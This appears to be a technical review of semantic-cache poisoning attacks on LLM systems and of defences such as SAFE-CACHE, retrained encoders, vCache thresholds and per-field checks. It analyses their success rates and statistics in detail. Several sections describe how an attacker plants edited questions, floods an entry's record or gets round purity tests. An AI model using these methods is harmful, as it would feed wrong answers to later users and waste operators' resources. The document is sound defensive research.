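The attacker is an ordinary user who can send questions, read the answers and tell whether an answer came from the cache or the LLM. The attacker can't compute or observe the system's embeddings, and doesn't know the similarity threshold, how the system groups its entries or when it updates them. The attacker knows the 300 or so frequent intents from earlier reconnaissance. The goal is to plant wrong answers for later users who ask about them.

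An attacker can do this step by step, by changing a word, checking whether the cache now confuses the two questions, keeping the change if it helped, and trying another. This requires only yes-or-no feedback, but the feedback has to come quickly. In Afiffy and colleagues' system, a new pair can enter the cache only at the next scheduled update. Until then, repeating the question brings the same LLM answer and no cache hit, so the attacker learns nothing. With daily updates, a 200-step search would take more than six months.

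Afiffy and colleagues therefore tested bulk insertion, in which the attacker submits all 900 edited questions without knowing which will work. The cache already holds six harmless pairs for each intent. The attack needs only one update because the attacker doesn't use the result of one attempt to design the next.

The delay is a feature of their own system, however. A basic semantic cache stores each new answer immediately. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues had their attacker send the target question after each attempt and check the answer to see whether the attack had worked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe an attack that tests every candidate on the target cache, although they consider it slow and easy to detect. Against a cache that stores answers immediately, an attacker could drop the edits that fail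 and keep the rest. The rate for 900 unselected edits may therefore understate how many matches a patient attacker could find.

### The two success rates and their uncertainty

The baseline uses MiniLM embeddings, and its two rates correspond to about 475 of the 900 MeTMaP-style edits and 533 of the 900 GPT-4.1 edits. For a share p of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

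This gives a margin of ±3.3 percentage points for the first rate and ±3.2 for the second. The two rates differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of √(3.3² + 3.2²), or about 4.6 points, so the true difference would plausibly lie between 2 and 11 points.

But the 900 items come in related groups of three, so they aren't independent. If the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the margin of error on the gap grows to about 6.5 points, slightly more than the gap. Both sets come from the RGB benchmark and may start from the same 300 questions. If so, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

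GPT-4.1's edits therefore probably matched stored questions somewhat more often than the MeTMaP-style ones. Afiffy and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4.1 changing the meaning while better preserving the embedding similarity. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their mix of edits, in how much text changes and perhaps in how many edits need a new answer, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The gap is about the same size under their SAFE-CACHE defence, but that result comes from the same questions, so it isn't independent confirmation.

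The mildest of the three edit levels produced the most cache hits, as expected from the ten-word example. The three edits for each intent appear to have come from the three levels, in which case the overall rates include the stronger edits, which matched less often. An attacker who used only the mildest level would get more matches, but some of those could be valid because a very small edit is more likely to leave the correct answer unchanged.

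The paper doesn't report separate results for entity, numeric, polarity and category edits, so it doesn't show which type gets past the cache most often. A breakdown would have reliably shown only large differences. With 225 edits of each type, the margin of error would be about 6.4 points for each rate and about 9 points for a comparison between two types. The numeric group would probably have fewer than 225 edits, because many of the original questions contain no number to change.

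### What the success rate counts

Afiffy and colleagues define the attack success rate as

ASR = adversarial pairs assigned to harmless clusters / all adversarial pairs

A cluster here is a group of stored pairs that the system treats as one intent. A single misplaced pair counts as a success, even if no user receives its answer. This strict rule was chosen as a stress test, on the reasoning that one bad entry can affect later updates of the cluster.

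The rule suits SAFE-CACHE, which groups its entries into clusters, but it can't apply literally to the baseline, GPTCache, which has none. Presumably, an edited question succeeds against GPTCache when its similarity to a stored harmless question reaches the threshold. The paper doesn't give that threshold or the share of true paraphrases that pass it, so 59.2% is hard to interpret. If 99% of paraphrases pass, the cache at least partly separates them from edited questions, but if only 60% pass, it barely does.

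A successful match leads to a wrong answer only if a later user asks about the affected intent and the lookup chooses the adversarial entry over the six harmless ones. Afiffy and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference between a match and a wrong answer. For their own defence, they report 14.27% for contaminated clusters and 8.0% for adversarial questions that trigger a hit at lookup.

The rate is also calculated per edit, but an attacker may care more about how many intents are affected. If each edit had an independent 59.2% chance of success, at least one of an intent's three edits would succeed for 1 − 0.408³, or 93%, of the intents. If the three always succeeded or failed together, that share would be 59.2%. The paper doesn't report the number of affected intents or the correlation needed to estimate it.

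The result doesn't transfer directly to commercial caches either. The baseline omits GPTCache's separate similarity evaluator. According to Wu and colleagues, the cloud caches from Azure, AWS and Alibaba use one model throughout, as the baseline does, but the providers don't disclose which model. A different model or threshold could make the rate much higher or lower.

### What happens to one planted entry

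An attacker can plant a correct answer about the 2022 physics prize in the cache and wait for someone to ask about the chemistry prize. If the similarity threshold is 0.9, the cache has no chemistry entry, and the user's question scores 0.93 against the physics question, the user gets the names of the three physicists.

The mistake also persists, because the cache treated the lookup as a hit, so the LLM never answered the chemistry question and the cache didn't store the right names. The next user who asks about chemistry in similar words gets the physicists too. This continues until someone words the question differently enough to score below 0.9. The LLM then answers it, the cache stores the new question with the correct answer, and most later chemistry questions match that entry instead.

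Now suppose the cache already holds six correct chemistry pairs, as in the experiment. The attacker asks the same physics question, which scores 0.93 against one of them, so the cache returns the names of the three chemists. The attack fails because the cache doesn't call the LLM and so has no new answer to store.

An edited question that passes the threshold therefore can't be planted in a cache that looks up each question before storing it. If it scores below the threshold, the cache stores it, but a later chemistry question will usually be closer to one of the six correct entries. So 59.2% doesn't estimate how often planting works in such a cache. It is closer to an estimate of how often someone who asks an edited question in good faith would get the original question's answer, provided the cache has no entry for the edited one.

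The attacker may not have to wait long for the chemistry entries to disappear. Wu and colleagues report that GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and, when full, removes either the oldest entry or the least recently used one. They simulate 500 users who together send about two requests per second. If every request were a new question, a cache that removes the oldest entry first would discard each entry after about 500 seconds. Alibaba's default lifetime for an entry is 10 seconds.

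Expiring cache entries quickly removes planted ones, but it also removes the correct entries that block planting. An attacker can restore an expired planted entry by resending the question. If the cache instead removes the least recently used entry, each false hit would help keep the planted entry in place.

### False hits in ordinary traffic

False hits are also common when nobody is attacking the cache. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) released several benchmarks for semantic caches, including one based on prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Zhang and colleagues replayed 63,796 of these prompts in order through a cache that used the small e5 model and a threshold of 0.90, and 84.2% of the hits were invalid. The invalid share was 85.8% on a benchmark of web searches and 46.7% on one of classification tasks.

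These percentages aren't comparable with the ASR, because the 59.2% is a share of edited questions and the 84.2% is a share of hits. A cache could reject nearly every edited question and still have mostly invalid hits, for example if its users rarely repeated a question and its few hits were accidental.

The 84.2% also depends heavily on the setup. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, used 60,000 prompts from the same LMArena benchmark with a larger e5 model, and 150,000 web searches with a gte model. They report errors as a share of all requests. Dividing by the hit rate gives the last column of this table:

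| Benchmark | Threshold | Requests that hit | Wrong, as a share of requests | Wrong, as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| LMArena | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| LMArena | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Even at the loose threshold of 0.80, only 11.4% of hits on LMArena returned wrong answers, far below 84.2%. The embedding model probably explains some of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model with CLS pooling, which is not that model's usual method.

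Another likely reason is how the cache fills up. Xin and Abouelseoud add every request to the cache, even after a hit. The LMArena prompts fall into about 3,500 classes of equivalent questions, averaging about 18 prompts each, so a later prompt nearly always has a valid match in the cache. Zhang and colleagues describe a cache that stores a question only after a miss. If their replay followed that rule, an early entry could keep matching unrelated questions and keep them from being stored, as the physics entry did with chemistry. The e5 models make this more likely because they give high similarity scores even to unrelated texts.

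An ordinary cache stores only misses, so the higher figure may be realistic for an operator who picks a threshold of 0.90 without testing it on the chosen model. That figure isn't a typical error rate for semantic caches.

Incorrect labels inflate the measured errors as well. The benchmarks count a hit as valid only if both prompts belong to the same class, even when the stored answer would work for both. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample of hits without seeing the labels. They combined those judgements with an LLM's classification of a larger sample, and estimate that 82% of the LMArena hits labelled wrong at similarities of 0.97 or more had reusable answers. The estimate for web searches is 88%. One such pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card".

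That correction lowers the wrong share of LMArena hits at a threshold of 0.97 from 7.1% to about 1.3%. Most of the errors that remained at 0.99 were probably labelling mistakes too, which helps explain why raising the threshold to that level halved the number of hits without reducing the wrong share. The labels are more accurate at lower similarities. In a sample of just 25 supposedly wrong LMArena matches between 0.80 and 0.97, the annotator judged only 12% to be reusable. The 84.2% relies on the same labels and is probably also too high, but these corrections can't simply be applied to it because they come from a different embedding model.

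A short test can make a cache look safer than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that with a fixed threshold, the hit rate and the error rate both rose as more prompts arrived, and the error rate was still rising when their runs ended. As a cache fills up, a new question is more likely to resemble a stored one, whether or not the stored answer fits.

Xin and Abouelseoud also used real customer-support messages sent to Amazon and Comcast on Twitter. In the Amazon data, about 1% of the best matches with similarities between 0.80 and 0.97 had a reusable answer. In the Comcast data, the share rose from 1% in the earlier messages to 5% in the later ones. These figures understate how many answers a cache could reuse, because a match counted as correct only if the company had sent nearly identical replies to both messages, even when differently worded replies addressed the same problem.

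Some false matches in this traffic look just like edited questions. Xin and Abouelseoud give the examples of pausing versus cancelling a subscription, converting audio to video versus video to audio, and George H. W. Bush versus George W. Bush. The users presumably wanted different things and weren't trying to fool a cache. The studies don't report what share of false hits involves such small changes rather than loosely related questions, so the 84.2% can't be used as an estimate for edited questions.

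### Attacks that add text

Most research on deliberate cache poisoning studies a different kind of attack. Wu and colleagues study questions worded to make the LLM give an answer the attacker chose, often by adding text to the question. In their test deployments, the attacks succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* instead uses a computer search to find a suffix that moves the question's embedding towards the target. Unlike someone who plants edited questions, these attackers can choose almost any answer that the LLM will produce.

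The added text can also make the attack easier to detect. An optimised suffix often looks like a string of unrelated words, which a perplexity filter can catch. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter, set to reject about 5% of harmless hits. It blocked 42.5% of the entries with optimised suffixes, but only 4.6% and 2.4% of those in two sets of more fluent attacks, which is no better than rejecting 5% at random.

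When Wu and colleagues set their perplexity filter to catch nearly all the attacks, its average precision was 0.22, so about 78 of every 100 questions it flagged were harmless. Perplexity filters are therefore of limited use even against the attacks they are best suited to detect.

Edited questions should be even harder for such a filter to catch, because rejecting the physics question from an attacker would also mean rejecting it from everyone who asks it in good faith.

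## Similarity defences made stronger: clusters, retrained embeddings and learned thresholds

Several defences keep the similarity score and try to make it more reliable, unlike perplexity filters, which examine a question by itself. SAFE-CACHE, from Afiffy and colleagues, compares a new question with the average of a group of stored question–answer pairs. Researchers at Redis, a database company, retrain the embedding model. vCache, from Schroeder and colleagues, learns a separate threshold for each stored question.

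### How SAFE-CACHE builds its clusters

SAFE-CACHE runs mostly offline, at scheduled updates. It joins each logged question to its answer and embeds the pair with MiniLM. The ten-word example shows why including the answer helps. Suppose the chemistry answer adds three names to the stored text and the physics answer adds three different ones, each with a vector at right angles to that of every other word. The similarity between the two pairs falls from 0.96 to 9.6/13, or 0.74. A paraphrase stored with the chemists' names scores 11.8/13, or 0.91, so it now ranks above the edited question. Short answers help less. With one-word answers, the paraphrase scores 0.89 and the edited question 0.87.

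The software then builds a graph that links any two pairs whose similarity is high enough, and divides it into communities with the Louvain method. Louvain starts with every pair alone and moves pairs into neighbouring groups as long as this improves the division. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. In the standard version, merging two groups counts as an improvement if the number of links between them exceeds

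D₁D₂ / 2m

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of link ends in each group, and m is the number of links in the whole graph. The formula gives roughly the number of links expected by chance.

In a small graph, three chemistry pairs are all linked to one another, three physics pairs are linked in the same way, and one link joins the two groups. Each group has 7 link ends and the graph has 7 links, so the formula gives 3.5 and the groups stay apart. Louvain merges groups much more readily in a large graph. With 300 intents of six fully linked pairs each, the graph has about 4,500 links. A group with one outside link has 31 link ends, so the formula gives 0.11 and a single link is enough to merge two intents. This is a known weakness of the method, although the calculation assumes that all links count equally.

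SAFE-CACHE therefore looks for clusters that contain a mixture. Its first test is purity, the share of a cluster C that belongs to its largest class:

purity(C) = max |C_k| / |C|

The second test is internal similarity, the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the cluster. A value below 0.85 on these tests marks a cluster as noisy. Afiffy and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.92 for the purity of clean clusters.

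Afiffy and colleagues then recompute the embeddings in each noisy cluster with a different encoder, a bge-small model they had fine-tuned to separate paraphrases from edited versions. They rebuild the graph for that cluster alone and run Louvain again, which may split the cluster into several intents.

The tuned Gemma-3 model writes extra paraphrases for clusters with fewer than five pairs, because an average of two or three embeddings is unstable. Finally, SAFE-CACHE computes each cluster's *centroid*, the average of its embeddings. When a new question arrives, the cache compares it with every centroid and returns the closest cluster's answer if the similarity is at least 0.80. Otherwise it sends the question to the LLM.

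Clustering and cleaning 1,800 pairs took about 24 seconds on a modest graphics card. Re-embedding took 4 seconds per noisy cluster, and writing paraphrases took about 10 seconds per small cluster. An operator can skip the paraphrases by using only clusters that reach five pairs naturally, but rare questions will then get fewer hits. Lookups were no slower than in the baseline cache.

### The training loss

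Afiffy and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on about 1,800 triplets. Each contains an anchor a, a paraphrase p with the same answer, and an edited version n. The loss has three terms:

L = L_triplet + λ₁ L_cosine + λ₂ L_direction

L_triplet = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

L_cosine = 1 − cos(a, p)

L_direction = −log(1 − cos(a, n) + ε)

The triplet term reaches zero once the edited version is farther from the anchor than the paraphrase is by at least a margin m. The cosine term pulls the paraphrase towards the anchor wherever the edited version lies. The direction term pushes the edited version away, and its penalty grows steeply as the similarity approaches 1. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

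Suppose distance is one minus the cosine, m is 0.2, the paraphrase scores 0.88 and the edited version 0.96. The three terms are then 0.28, 0.12 and 3.2, so the direction term dominates unless its weight is small. If training moves the scores to 0.95 and 0.60, the terms become 0, 0.05 and 0.9. The triplet term is now zero, but the direction term still pushes the embeddings apart, and would do so even past a right angle, where it turns negative. That is more separation than a cache needs, and it could distort how the encoder represents questions that are merely related.

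### Results

The 14.27% and 20.3% in this table are about 73% and 66% lower, in relative terms, than the embedding-only baseline's 52.77% and 59.2%.

| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MeTMaP-style edits placed in harmless clusters | 14.27% | 12.1–16.7% |
| The same, clustering on questions without answers | 32.66% | 29.7–35.8% |
| GPT-4.1 edits placed in harmless clusters | 20.3% | About 17.7–22.9%, if the edits were independent |
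| Edited questions that triggered a hit at a threshold of 0.80 | 8.0% | 1.1–14.9% |
| "Cache precision" at a threshold of 0.80 | 78.0% | 68.7–87.3% |

The baseline is only loosely comparable because it has no clusters to contaminate. The first two rows are more comparable, since both use the same measure on the same 2,700 entries. Adding the answers cut leakage by more than half, a drop of 18 percentage points.

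In a separate test on 1,000 pairings of a harmless entry with an adversarial one, adding the answers increased the average distance by 0.05. The average increased in all 10,000 bootstrap resamples, but individual pairings could still have moved closer together. If the reported effect size of 0.57 is the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, and the gains are roughly normally distributed, about 28% of the pairings did.

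It is unclear how much the tuned encoder contributes. The full system and the ablation's "Q&A clustering" version both have a leakage of 14.27%, and no ablation run omits the encoder. Even a successful split would not prove that the encoder was responsible. Running Louvain on one small cluster makes m small, so groups that merged in the full graph may separate even with the old embeddings.

The contaminated clusters had a median contamination ratio of 0.33. If that is the share of edited pairs, it matches a cluster with six harmless pairs and all three of the attacker's edits. Such a cluster has a purity of at most 0.67, so the first test should have flagged it. Either the cleaning often failed to split flagged clusters, or Afiffy and colleagues measured the ratio before cleaning.

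### Leakage and runtime attacks

The 14.27% and the 8.0% measure different events. Leakage happens during an update, when the software puts an edited question and its answer into a harmless cluster. A runtime attack succeeds when someone sends an edited question that scores at least 0.80 against a centroid.

Afiffy and colleagues attribute the lower runtime figure to harmless pairs outnumbering edited ones, in which case a few edited pairs may not move the centroid much. For example, if six harmless pairs have the same embedding and one edited pair has a similarity of 0.74 to them, the centroid of all seven still has a similarity of 0.995 to the harmless pairs.

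However, an unmoved centroid doesn't protect the users whom the attacker wants to mislead. Their harmless question still matches the cluster, and the answer they get depends on how the cache chooses among the answers stored there. Three edited pairs among nine do no harm if the cache returns the most common answer, but they could do a lot of harm if it returns the newest. Neither percentage measures how often these users get the attacker's answer.

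The difference between the two figures may be due to chance, since the runtime interval runs from 1.1% to 14.9%, which includes 14.27%. A simple test with only about 60 independent questions would give an interval of that width. Afiffy and colleagues describe thresholds from 0.75 to 0.85 as a stable range because the results there didn't differ significantly, but with intervals this wide, even fairly large differences would not be significant.

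The meaning of "cache precision" is also unclear. Precision is normally the share of hits that are correct, and it usually rises with a stricter threshold. Afiffy and colleagues report that their cache precision falls as the threshold gets stricter, and that the ASR "shows the opposite pattern". With fixed centroids, a stricter threshold can only remove hits, so the runtime ASR can't rise. Their cache precision behaves like recall, the share of harmless questions that get a hit. If 78.0% is recall, 22% of harmless questions went to the LLM unnecessarily. If it is precision, 22% of the cache's hits were wrong.

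### Weak points of the design

The purity test requires the class of every pair. The researchers built the test set, so they knew which pairs were harmless and which intent each belonged to. An operator has only an unlabelled log, and one who could already identify the attacker's entries could delete them without the test. If the detector used the test set's labels, the reported leakage is lower than an operator should expect. Grouping pairs by their stored answers might substitute for the labels, at least for answers as short as "Costco", but an LLM can word the same long answer in many ways.

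Even with perfect labels, a cluster can contain an edited pair and still pass a purity cut-off of 0.85. Six harmless pairs and one edited pair give a purity of 6/7, or 0.857. A second edited pair lowers it to 0.75, which fails. An attacker who gets only one edit into each cluster would therefore avoid this test.

The second test is weaker than Afiffy and colleagues describe. They write that the lowest similarity in a cluster must exceed 0.85, but their formula computes the mean. Suppose six harmless pairs have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and a seventh pair has only 0.62 to each of them. The mean is 0.856, so the cluster passes. A true minimum would catch this outlier. However, it would also flag many harmless clusters in which two users had worded a question very differently, and it would miss an edited pair that has a similarity of 0.9 to every other pair.

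The stored centroids include answers, but an incoming question has no answer yet. In the ten-word example with three-word answers, the edited question scores 9.6/√130, or 0.84, against the stored chemistry pair, while the good paraphrase scores 0.77. A threshold of 0.80 would therefore accept the edited question and reject the paraphrase. Answers corrected this order when SAFE-CACHE sorted its stored pairs, but they can't do so at lookup. Averaging several wordings in a centroid may raise the paraphrase's score in practice, but the incoming question still lacks an answer to compare.

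The encoders are mismatched in a similar way. The tuned bge model re-embeds the refined clusters, while MiniLM embeds incoming questions. Cosine similarity between vectors from two separately trained models means very little, so the system presumably recomputes the centroids with MiniLM. If so, the tuned encoder affects which pairs share a cluster but not how a new question is compared with that cluster. The software also uses the same link threshold for both encoders, although Afiffy and colleagues warn that their centroid threshold applies only to MiniLM.

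The encoder's training data resemble part of the test, because an LLM wrote the edited versions in the training triplets and GPT-4.1 wrote one of the two test sets. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes how LLM-written negatives for search training carry traces of style, which a model can learn to recognise instead of learning the difference in meaning. The simplest form of this shortcut is less likely here because an LLM wrote the paraphrases too. The encoder could still have learned to recognise the edits LLMs typically make, and it might miss a person's edits more often.

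Afiffy and colleagues leave attacks aimed at centroids to future work. A more patient attacker than theirs could send the physics question in a dozen wordings, so that physics pairs outnumber chemistry pairs in any cluster that holds both. Sending many edits could also trigger the next update sooner, because SAFE-CACHE starts an update when the distribution of cache misses among clusters shifts enough. *LaCache* points out that attackers can freely optimise their queries against a defence, since the victim never sees those queries. In its tests, no existing defence withstood every variant of the attack.

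### Several encoders or a secret prefix

Zhang and colleagues tested two cheaper changes to the similarity check. One computes the cosine under three encoders and rejects a hit if the lowest score is too low. The other, key salting, adds the same secret text to every question before embedding it, so an attacker can't calculate the exact vectors in advance. This table gives the share of poisoned entries that each method blocked when set to reject about 5% of harmless hits:

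| Method | Fluent rewrites | Appended wrong answers | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Lowest of three encoders | 31.3% | 36.1% | 98.6% |
| Secret prefix | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% |

Both methods work well against strings that a computer has tuned to collide with a target. They do much worse on natural text, which includes edited questions. Adding the same three words to both versions of the ten-word question raises their similarity from 0.96 to 0.97. Using several encoders helps only when they make different mistakes, but all 29 models in the MeTMaP tests had much the same weakness.

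In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang and colleagues compare semantic matching to a hash function without the "avalanche effect", in which changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output. An embedding must give paraphrases similar outputs, and adding a secret prefix doesn't change that.

### Training on hard negatives

Retraining the encoder addresses the problem more directly, because it can make the embedding keep details that an ordinary model drops. This method trains the encoder on hard negatives. Edited questions are ideal for this, because even one in a batch provides a strong training signal to separate it from the original.

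Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to retrain embeddings for semantic caches in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model with 149 million parameters, on pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not. Their loss uses only the hardest pairs in each batch, which are the duplicates that the model places far apart and the non-duplicates that it places close together. Precision rose from 64% to 84% on questions from Quora, and from 78% to 92% on a small set of medical questions.

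They also trained a version entirely on LLM-written examples. Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, generated about 35,000 examples from real medical questions. Precision on the human-written medical test rose from 78% to 87%, and recall from 89% to 90%.

These negatives, however, were new questions rather than edits of the originals. The prompt told the LLM that they should not be "simple rewordings or slight variations of the original". In one example, "How to reduce stress?" becomes a question about how athletes can manage stress during competitions. A model can learn to separate such pairs from the several new words, which doesn't teach it that one changed year matters.

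Training too long on one subject made the model worse at others. After six passes through the Quora data, precision was 22% higher than the original model's on Quora but 8% lower on the medical questions. With a single pass and smaller updates, medical precision rose by 4%.

The follow-up model was trained on much more varied data. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) started from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder in Afiffy and colleagues' baseline, and trained it on 8 million pairs, including adversarial examples, ordinary paraphrases and questions from specialised fields. They then filled a Redis cache with every candidate sentence from a test set of 74,265 pairs, 45% of them true matches.

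Their results depend on how one measures success. The usual measure, PR-AUC, asks whether labelled matches score higher than labelled non-matches. A cache has a harder task, because it uses the highest-scoring entry in the whole store. Baral and colleagues therefore introduced P-CHR AUC, which averages precision over every possible hit rate. If a share p of questions has a valid match, even a perfect system can't exceed

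p + p ln(1/p)

Its precision is 1 until it has served all the valid matches, then falls as it serves the rest. With p = 0.45, the ceiling is 0.81.

| Embedding model | PR-AUC | P-CHR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Redis model of 2026, trained on 8 million pairs | 0.833 | 0.445 |
| Redis model of 2025, first version | 0.738 | 0.394 |
| Best general-purpose model on each measure | 0.660 | 0.380 |

Retraining improved the ranking by 0.17 but the cache measure by only 0.07. Both gains may be smaller on other data, since the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. The cache measure counts a hit as valid only if it finds the labelled partner, so all the models lose credit when they find another stored sentence that would have done as well. Baral and colleagues don't report the adversarial examples separately, so the table doesn't show how well the new model handles changes of name,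 number, polarity or category.

Researchers in document search already generate negatives that more closely resemble edited questions. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) gave GPT-5 a query, a relevant passage and an existing negative, and asked for a new passage that was close to the query in wording and topic but irrelevant or contradictory. *Negative Matters* (2025) also adds LLM-written hard negatives to the standard contrastive loss. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* proposes identifying what makes a passage relevant and changing that element, and it adds a training penalty against learning the LLM's style.

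Any of these recipes could produce training data for a cache, but the labels would need the same checks as a test set. A mislabelled pair, such as the 2012 and 1948 Olympics questions, would train the model to place two questions with the same answer further apart. The mix of edits also matters, because a model trained mainly on changed names might remain poor at detecting changed years, just as Cao's weights for simple negations hardly helped with harder edits.

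### A learned threshold for each entry

vCache leaves the embedding alone and changes the decision. An operator chooses a maximum error rate δ, such as 2%. Each stored question then keeps its own record of past matches, with the similarity of each match and whether the stored answer was correct. From this record, vCache estimates the probability that the answer will be correct at similarity s:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

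This S-shaped curve rises from 0 to 1. The probability is one half at s = t, and γ sets the curve's steepness. The learned t should be high for an entry about a subject with many near neighbours and lower for an isolated entry.

The cache gives a wrong answer only if it reuses the stored answer and that answer is wrong. If it reuses the answer with probability r, the error rate is r(1 − p), which stays within the limit when

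r ≤ δ / (1 − p)

With t = 0.90, γ = 100 and δ = 0.02, a similarity of 0.95 gives p = 0.993, and the cache can always reuse the stored answer. At 0.93, p is 0.953, and the cache can reuse the answer 42% of the time. At 0.90, it can do so 4% of the time. The cache chooses at random with these probabilities. When it doesn't reuse the answer, it calls the LLM, checks whether the stored answer would have been correct, and adds the result to the record.

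With only a few observations, t is uncertain, so vCache uses a more cautious value from the upper part of t's confidence range. If that value is 0.92 instead of 0.90, the permitted reuse at a similarity of 0.93 falls from 42% to 7%. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a simplified vCache-style cache whose hit rate rose to about 85% without this adjustment, but whose accuracy fell below that of the live LLM.

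The method can stay within its error limit even when ordinary users send edited questions. If paraphrases of the chemistry question score 0.88 and physics questions score 0.96, no rising curve fits the record well, so the estimate of p stays low and the cache keeps calling the LLM. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, it would reuse the answer for only 4% of matches, so the entry would save very few LLM calls.

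Low hit rates can occur even without such confusion. Schroeder and colleagues report more hits and fewer errors with vCache than with fixed thresholds. But when Xin and Abouelseoud ported vCache's decision rule line by line, errors stayed far below the target, and the cache reused answers for at most a few percent of requests. An entry needs six observations before its answer can be reused. It starts with two artificial observations, so the other four must come from real matches. This test stored every request as a new entry, and each request adds at most one observation to an existing entry, so entries receive at most one real observation on average.

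Storing fewer entries would give each one more observations. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes vCache's standard protocol as storing a question only after a miss, while Xin and Abouelseoud say they followed vCache's own test code. This difference may explain part of the gap in hit rates.

The limit also applies only to how often a reused answer differs from what the LLM would have said, so the share of false answers can be higher than the "error rate" suggests. In the experiment in *Many Steps into One*, 62–92% of the hits were wrong when judged against the known correct answers, because the LLM's own answers were wrong about as often.

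### The error bound under attack

The bound assumes that future matches will resemble the recorded ones. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang and colleagues place vCache among studies of benign traffic, where that is reasonable. An attacker can violate this assumption, or satisfy it and still harm particular users.

Suppose a cache has no chemistry entry, and an attacker plants the physics question. The attacker then sends 980 paraphrases of it that score about 0.93, while 20 real users ask chemistry questions that get the same score. The stored answer is correct for 98% of these requests, so an estimate of p = 0.98 is accurate. With δ = 0.02, the formula allows the cache to reuse the answer every time. The overall error rate is within the 2% limit, but all 20 real users get the names of the physicists. The curve depends only on the similarity score, so it can't separate the two groups.

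If the attacker now stops, every later match at that score comes from a chemistry question, and the error rate for those matches can rise far above 2%. Random checks will eventually correct the estimate, but if the cache checks 5% of requests, an average of 19 users will receive the wrong names before the first check. That check then adds only one unfavourable observation to a long favourable record. vCache's bound therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can supply much of the traffic that an entry learns from.

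The attacker can also use the learning process to remove the cache's savings. Sending many edited questions close to a popular entry fills its record with failures, so the cache rarely reuses its answer and calls the LLM instead. Nobody gets a wrong answer and the bound still holds, but the operator pays for the extra calls. Limiting how many observations each account can contribute would make both attacks harder, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

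## Defences that compare the parts of a question

A similarity score reduces every difference between two questions to one number, so seven matching words can outweigh one decisive change. Other defences use the score only to find a candidate in the cache. Separate checks then compare the names, the numbers and dates, the polarity and the kind of answer each question needs. The cache reuses the stored answer to k for a new question q only if all of these conditions hold:

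- cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ
- names(k) = names(q)
- numbers(k) = numbers(q)
- polarity(k) = polarity(q)
- kind(k) = kind(q)

### Why one failed check must be enough

It may seem natural to combine the checks into an overall score, but averaging brings back the original problem. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, present a system called SafeCache (unrelated to SAFE-CACHE) that lists the conditions under which a stored answer is safe to reuse. It compares each condition with the facts in the new request. If mᵢ is the best match score for condition i, the overall mismatch across M conditions is

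mismatch = (1/M) Σ (1 − mᵢ)

Suppose the stored Nobel question has four parts: winner, Nobel Prize, 2022 and chemistry. The physics question matches the first three perfectly and scores 0.6 on the field. The mismatch in the field, the part that matters, is averaged with three perfect matches, so the overall mismatch is only 0.4/4, or 0.1.

SafeCache therefore has a separate yes-or-no guard that blocks direct reuse after any explicit contradiction, however high the average is. The guard's conditions mostly concern safety, such as whether a user has permission to see something, so it isn't a ready-made test for the four kinds of edit, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same for any list of parts.

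Requiring every check to pass rejects some valid hits. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 3% of paraphrases, and their errors are independent, only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the paraphrases pass all four. The checks also overlap little, so one often can't catch what another misses. An edit that changes only the year correctly passes the name, polarity and answer checks, so only the number check can catch it.

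### The four edits, one check at a time

| Edit | Check that catches it | A similar edit that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the Statue of Liberty → Eiffel Tower | Names | *Good Sam* the series → *Good Sam* the film |
| Super Bowl in 2022 → 2023 | Numbers and dates | Super Bowl LVI → LVII |
| Largest planet → smallest planet | Polarity, if it has a list of opposites | Lincoln's successor → predecessor, if the list lacks both words |
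| Nobel Prize for chemistry → physics | Kind of answer, if it has a list of fields | Gaffer → key grip on a film, if the list lacks both jobs |

Three of the errors in the last column occur because the check recognises neither of the terms that differ. A check that looks only for digits finds no number in "Super Bowl LVI" or "Super Bowl LVII", so both questions give an empty set and the check passes. If the list of film jobs included "gaffer" but not "key grip", the sets would differ and the cache would correctly reject the match. A checker could reject every question in which it finds nothing, but most questions contain no number, so the cache would rarely produce a hit.

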